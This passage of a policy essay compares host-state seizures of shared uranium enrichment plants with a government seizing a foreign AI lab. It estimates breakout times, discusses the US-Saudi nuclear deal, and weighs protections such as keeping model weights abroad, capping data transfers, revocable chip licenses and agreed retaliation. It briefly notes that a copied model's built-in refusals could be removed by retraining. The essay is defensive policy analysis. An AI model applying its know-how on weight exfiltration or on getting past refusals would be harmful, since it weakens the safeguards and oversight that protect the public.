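A careful government would combine the two. It would recruit an insider to copy the weights and code, wait until it had enough chips, and then seize the office to get its staff. Under the fast assumptions above, this would cut the time from seizure to breakout from 12.5 months to 2.25. The home state would start counting when officials entered the building, but by then the part of the plan that saved most of the time would already be complete.

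## Rules and technical barriers against a host-state takeover

For more than twenty years, nuclear experts have been planning for host-state takeovers of uranium enrichment plants. These plants raise the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Their machines can make fuel for power stations or, with more work, material for bombs.

In 2004 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, asked a group of experts whether countries could share nuclear fuel plants instead of each building its own. The group's report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (IAEA, 2005), identified breakout by the host as one of the main risks of a shared plant. In that scenario, the host creates a political emergency, expels the multinational staff, withdraws from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (which also ends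 its inspection agreement) and runs the plant alone.

### The remedies of 2005

The IAEA group thought a shared plant would be safer than a national one if people from several countries ran it and the partners' activities were closely intertwined. It cited Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, and Eurodif, a consortium whose only plant was in France, as models that already worked.

A host could also agree in advance to give up its right to withdraw from the treaty, to let inspections continue if the partnership broke up, or to return the equipment and materials it had received. To reduce the risk from a takeover, the partners could limit the host's legal authority at the site or build only in countries that already had the technology.

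The group made only modest claims for these measures. It said a breakout would alienate the partners, might lead to retaliation and would alert other governments, "hopefully within the 3 months necessary to do something about it". The treaty also requires three months' notice from a country that withdraws.

The group also described a milder case, in which the host takes over the plant but stays in the treaty. Other governments would find this harder to punish, because the host could say it was still making only reactor fuel. A government that seized an AI lab could similarly claim it would keep the lab's work within the agreed limits.

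### How quickly a seized plant could make bomb material

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which reflect both how much uranium a plant processes and how far it enriches it. According to Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's nuclear program, producing the material for five weapons from natural uranium takes 19,464 SWU, or 3,893 per weapon. Starting with uranium already enriched to 5 percent, which is roughly reactor fuel, it takes 5,987 SWU, or 1,197 per weapon. More than two-thirds of the enrichment work is therefore done by the time uranium reaches 5 percent.

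The shortest possible time to enrich enough uranium for one weapon is the work needed divided by the plant's yearly capacity. Urenco's plant at Almelo in the Netherlands can do 5.1 million SWU a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026). One weapon needs 3,893 SWU, which would take the plant 0.00076 years, or 6.7 hours.

| Plant | Capacity (SWU a year) | One weapon's material from natural uranium | One weapon's material from 5 percent uranium |
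|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian site with 3,132 centrifuges | About 14,300 | 99 days | 31 days |
| One unit of a commercial plant | 500,000 | 2.8 days | 21 hours |
| Almelo | 5,100,000 | 6.7 hours | 2.1 hours |
| Georges Besse II, France | 7,500,000 | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The Iranian capacity is the one implied by Iran Watch's estimates, and the French figure comes from the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*.

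No commercial plant could do this in a few hours, because operators connect the centrifuges to make fuel and a host would first have to rearrange them. In *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Goldston, Walker and Glaser calculated that if a host rearranged one 500,000 SWU unit of a plant eight times that size, the unit could make enough uranium for 17 bombs a month, or one every 1.8 days. It would use fuel the plant had produced in the previous ten days and whatever the other units kept producing. That is about half the speed the table gives, though the two sources may assume different amounts of uranium per bomb.

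Even if the rearrangement took a few weeks, the host would be far ahead of a slow diplomatic response. Over three months, that one unit could make enough material for about 51 bombs. A small plant would give more warning but might not be worth building. American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough material for one bomb, according to *After the deal* (2015), an article from Princeton University. A plant that took that long, starting from natural uranium, could have a capacity of only 3,893 SWU, less than a thousandth of Almelo's.

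The host would still have to turn the material into a weapon. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* points out that breakout time does not include designing and assembling a bomb, which some people thought would take Iran two years. But a government could do that work in small, hidden workshops, so other countries would have their best chance to act while the material was still at the plant.

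### The American agreement with Saudi Arabia

These questions became urgent again in 2026, when the United States and Saudi Arabia announced an agreement on July 22 that would let American companies sell nuclear technology to the kingdom. The Trump administration sent the agreement to Congress on August 24. On December 1, Zengerle (2026) reported in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* that the Senate would vote within days on a resolution to stop it. Two days later, AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states, still expected the agreement to take effect that month (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026).

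Under the agreement, an enrichment plant could go ahead only after the two governments spent two years studying whether it made commercial sense and then agreed in writing, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that opposes the deal. The plant could enrich uranium up to 5 percent, or up to 20 percent after another study. Press reports describe a *black-box plant*, which American staff would build and run without letting Saudi Arabia see the technology. The details may be in two classified side letters.

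If the study goes against an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another country after ten years. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) attributes this to The Wall Street Journal.

Urenco already runs a black-box plant in New Mexico, where Americans have no access to the centrifuge technology. But nobody expects the United States to seize it for bomb material, since the country already has nuclear weapons. Saudi Arabia has none, and its crown prince has said it would get them if Iran did.

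The Arms Control Association warns that Saudi Arabia could try to seize or nationalize the plant if relations with Washington broke down, and wants Congress to ask how the administration would respond. Davenport (2023) had already written in *Saudi Push for Enrichment Raises Concerns* that it was unclear what the United States would do if Riyadh nationalized such a plant.

Washington Examiner's *If the Saudis want a nuclear arsenal* (2026), an opinion article by Andrea Stricker and Tyler Stapleton, argues that little would stop Riyadh. It cites Saudi Arabia's takeover of the American-owned oil company Aramco in 1980 and warns that a future president might have to consider military action. Aramco is a fairly mild precedent, because the Saudi government acquired it in stages and paid the owners. But it shows that American ownership and staff did not prevent the host state from taking over a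 valuable asset.

American law gives the United States a right to demand its equipment back only if the partner explodes a nuclear device or violates its IAEA inspection agreement. A Saudi government that nationalized the plant and kept letting inspectors in might do neither. By the time it clearly did either, the demand would probably come too late.

A black-box plant might also leak knowledge without a seizure. The deal's separate inspection arrangement covers only sites of American-Saudi cooperation. The Arms Control Association said in a brief published on November 30, 2026, before the Senate vote, that the arrangement would not guarantee access to undeclared sites or to places where Saudi engineers developed centrifuges without nuclear material.

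### The case for the agreement

Supporters of the US-Saudi nuclear deal think the alternative is worse. In the Atlantic Council's *What to know about the new US-Saudi nuclear deal* (2026), the nuclear energy specialist Jennifer Gordon says that Saudi Arabia was going to buy nuclear technology anyway, either from the United States and its allies or from Russia or China. American involvement preserves US influence over the program, and American companies would run any enrichment plant. The nuclear analyst David Albright makes a similar argument about Pakistan as a possible partner, according to JINSA's *Trump Risks Aiding and Abetting a Nuclear Arms Race*, though the article doubts that the deal is wise.

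The argument is plausible for reactors, which several countries sell, but weaker for enrichment. The Arms Control Association notes that neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, and that both have commercial reasons to sell it fuel instead. Matthew Kroenig, another of the Atlantic Council's experts, supports closer relations with Riyadh but thinks the two-year study should conclude that Saudi Arabia can import its fuel.

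There is also time to change course. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects that negotiating the details of any enrichment project would take a long time and bring further restrictions. It also warns that other countries may ask for the same terms. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in its agreement with the United States, but can reopen the agreement if a neighbor gets a better deal.

### Assuming that a seizure will happen

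The safest way to judge a shared enrichment plant may be to ignore who runs it. In 2025 American negotiators reportedly offered Iran a place in a regional enrichment consortium. *An "Enrichment Consortium" Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma* (Nephew and Clawson, 2025) argued that Washington should assume Iran could later seize any centrifuges on its soil, whatever the contracts said and whoever ran them at first. It also argued that foreign inspectors would not solve the problem, because Iran could take them hostage and use them as human shields.

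In 2015, Alexander Glaser, Frank von Hippel and Zia Mian of Princeton proposed that Iran's neighbors and some of the major powers buy part of Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. The partners would have full access to the plant, and any that already knew how to enrich uranium would learn nothing dangerous there.

These positions are compatible. Iran already had Natanz, so foreign partners would have added observers without adding centrifuges. Observers can warn that a breakout has begun, but they don't slow it. A company that opens an AI lab abroad adds a capability that was not there before, so Nephew and Clawson's rule is the better guide. Before Google gives its London office a model, it would be cautious to ask what Britain could do with that model if it seized the office.

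### Protecting an AI lab

An AI lab differs from an enrichment plant in that the host can copy its most valuable part, the weights, and probably wants its staff to stay. Most protective measures therefore work much better if the host has not yet obtained a copy.

| Measure | If the host has no copy of the weights | If the host has a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping weights abroad | Denies the host the model | Too late for that model |
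| Logins that headquarters can revoke | Cut off models, code and tools | Cut off updates and anything not yet copied |
| Chips that need a renewable license | Could stop a new training run | Could stop the copied model from running on those chips |
| A right for staff to leave | May deprive the host of people it cannot replace | Still useful, but the host needs fewer people |
| Inspectors | Can look for a large training run | Can count chips but cannot find every copy |
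| Agreed retaliation | May have a year or more to work | May have only a few months |
| Return of property | Works for computers | Cannot undo the copying |

A company could keep its model weights abroad by letting researchers in London use models on servers in California without being able to download them. It could also limit how quickly data leaves those servers. A model of 2.8 terabytes, the size of the open model in the earlier example, would take about 37 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits a second, but 32 days if the company capped outgoing data at 1 megabyte a second. That cap would still allow more than 150,000 words of text a second, enough to send the model's answers to a large office.

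Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar limit for another purpose. Chips would be placed in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group but slow ones outside it. A group could run trained models but could not efficiently join a large training run elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

A cap on data transfers would hinder some research. Studying how a model works internally, or fixing a failed training run, may require moving far more data than a slow connection allows. A company could do that work only in its home country, but its foreign office would then be less useful. An insider could still steal code, or spread the copying over months, but the cap would at least give the company's security staff time to notice.

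**Revocable access.** The June 2026 cut-off of Anthropic's models showed that a company can withdraw remote access within hours. Chips in the host's own data centers are harder to switch off. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would need an operating license from an international regulator, which could presumably refuse to renew the license after a takeover. None of the nuclear proposals above includes a comparable way to disable a seized enrichment plant.

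The technology is not ready, though. A government that had existing chips in its possession could probably remove the controls on them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that secure new chips would take at least two years. A separate security processor, fitted beside an existing chip inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it, might take one to two years to develop and another year to make and install. A project that began in December 2026 would therefore finish between late 2028 and late 2029.

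Host governments would also have to accept chips that foreigners could disable. They might suspect a hidden backdoor and would have a strong reason to stockpile unrestricted chips beforehand. They may find an international regulator easier to accept than the US Commerce Department, but it would probably act more slowly.

**A right to leave.** A government that seized an AI lab might ban foreign experts from leaving, whereas in the nuclear scenario the host expels them. An agreement could forbid such bans for lab employees and their families, and promise them visas elsewhere. The company could prepare by paying for relocation in advance and by making sure that no foreign office had everyone needed to train a frontier model. Dividing the work this way is the AI equivalent of the intertwined operations that the IAEA group recommended.

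A host state's guarantee that lab staff can leave the country would be least reliable in a crisis, because a government willing to break its promises about AI would probably break this one too. The government may also refuse to extend the guarantee to its own citizens. But an exit ban is easier to detect than a secret training run. If the agreement treated a ban as a violation in itself, other countries could respond before the host had built anything.

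**Inspectors.** An open seizure would be obvious without inspectors. They would be more useful afterwards, if the host let them stay, because they could check whether its data centers had begun training a forbidden model. They could do much less to track copies of the lab's weights. Inspectors can track uranium by comparing the amounts entering and leaving a plant, but copying a file leaves the original unchanged.

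**Agreed retaliation.** The partners could agree in advance how to respond to a seizure, for example by ending access, stopping deliveries of chips and spare parts, and freezing assets. A prepared response would be faster and perhaps more believable. But retaliation can hurt both sides, as it did in the dispute over Nexperia, and the United States might hesitate to punish an ally like Britain.

Retaliation would also need time to work. On the illustrative estimates above, a host with the weights might achieve breakout in 2.25 months in the fast case, less than the three months the IAEA group hoped for, while a host with only the people would need at least 8.5 months. Chip sanctions could do serious damage in 8.5 months, but they might barely affect a host that already had enough chips and expected to achieve breakout in about two months. Keeping the weights abroad therefore also makes retaliation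 more useful.

### Why returning the weights would not help

The IAEA group could sensibly ask a host to return centrifuges, because a centrifuge can be in only one place. Inspectors could count the machines and check their serial numbers. If Britain seized an office and later returned Google's disks or promised to delete every copy, nobody could prove that it had not kept one.

Compensation would not remove the host state's copy of the weights, so a successful expropriation claim might cover the owner's losses without restoring the restraint regime. Even bombing would be less effective than it is against an enrichment plant, because a copy of the weights might survive on a portable drive after the data center was destroyed.

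In a comparable nuclear case, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan copied centrifuge blueprints while working for Urenco in the Netherlands in the 1970s. According to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, Khan used the blueprints and his European contacts to build the plant that produced the fuel for Pakistan's first bomb, then sold old parts and blueprints to others. Urenco could not have stopped this by recovering the copies.

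Centrifuge blueprints still left a great deal of work to do. Iraq started a secret centrifuge program in the summer of 1987 and, even with help from several disaffected German engineers, did not test a modified version of an old Urenco design until January 1991. By contrast, a government with stolen weights and suitable chips could have a working model within days. Once the weights have been copied, the remaining barriers are chips, people and time.

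Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers could design AI systems that refuse to help break international agreements, a barrier that would remain in a copied model. They think this is probably feasible for systems like those of 2024 after a few years of research. The refusal might delay a host state, but it would be unwise to rely on it because someone who holds the weights can retrain the model.

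### Takeover in proposals for AI agreements

Scher and Thiergart's proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement deal mainly with governments that cheat in secret. Their study leaves out enforcement and mentions withdrawal conditions only as something else a treaty might contain. It does not cover what should happen if a host openly takes over a foreign company's lab. This omission is reasonable because detecting a violation and punishing it are different problems, but a treaty built only from these proposals would lack a rule for this case.

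Some of their measures would help anyway. They recommend keeping AI chips in fewer countries, so that fewer governments could train a frontier model. A host outside that group might seize a lab but lack the chips to use it. The few countries that kept large data centers could use a seized lab more easily, so any foreign-owned labs there would need more protection.

They also want safeguards that make a forbidden training run take at least a hundred times as long, so a run that would normally take a month would take more than eight years. But they have in mind a government trying to avoid detection. A government that had seized a lab openly could expel the inspectors, unplug the cameras and run the lab's chips at full speed. Only controls built into the chips might still slow it down.

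An agreement could partly close this gap by making the takeover itself a violation. It could list the acts that count as a takeover, such as appointing a manager, demanding model weights or barring researchers from leaving, and require the host state to explain any such act within days. The United States can demand the return of nuclear equipment only after the recipient sets off a nuclear explosion or breaks an inspection agreement. An AI agreement that waited for proof of a forbidden model would have much the same weakness.

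The list would need care, because governments also intervene in companies for ordinary reasons. A court might freeze an office's assets in a commercial dispute, or the police might stop an employee from leaving during a fraud investigation. The partners would need a quick way to tell these cases from a takeover, or they might cut off a lab and cause the breakdown they were trying to prevent.

Such a clause would also bind only members of the agreement, so the home state would have to rely on what it could withhold from a host that had never joined. A member that used secret orders might not trigger the clause unless an employee broke the law by reporting them.
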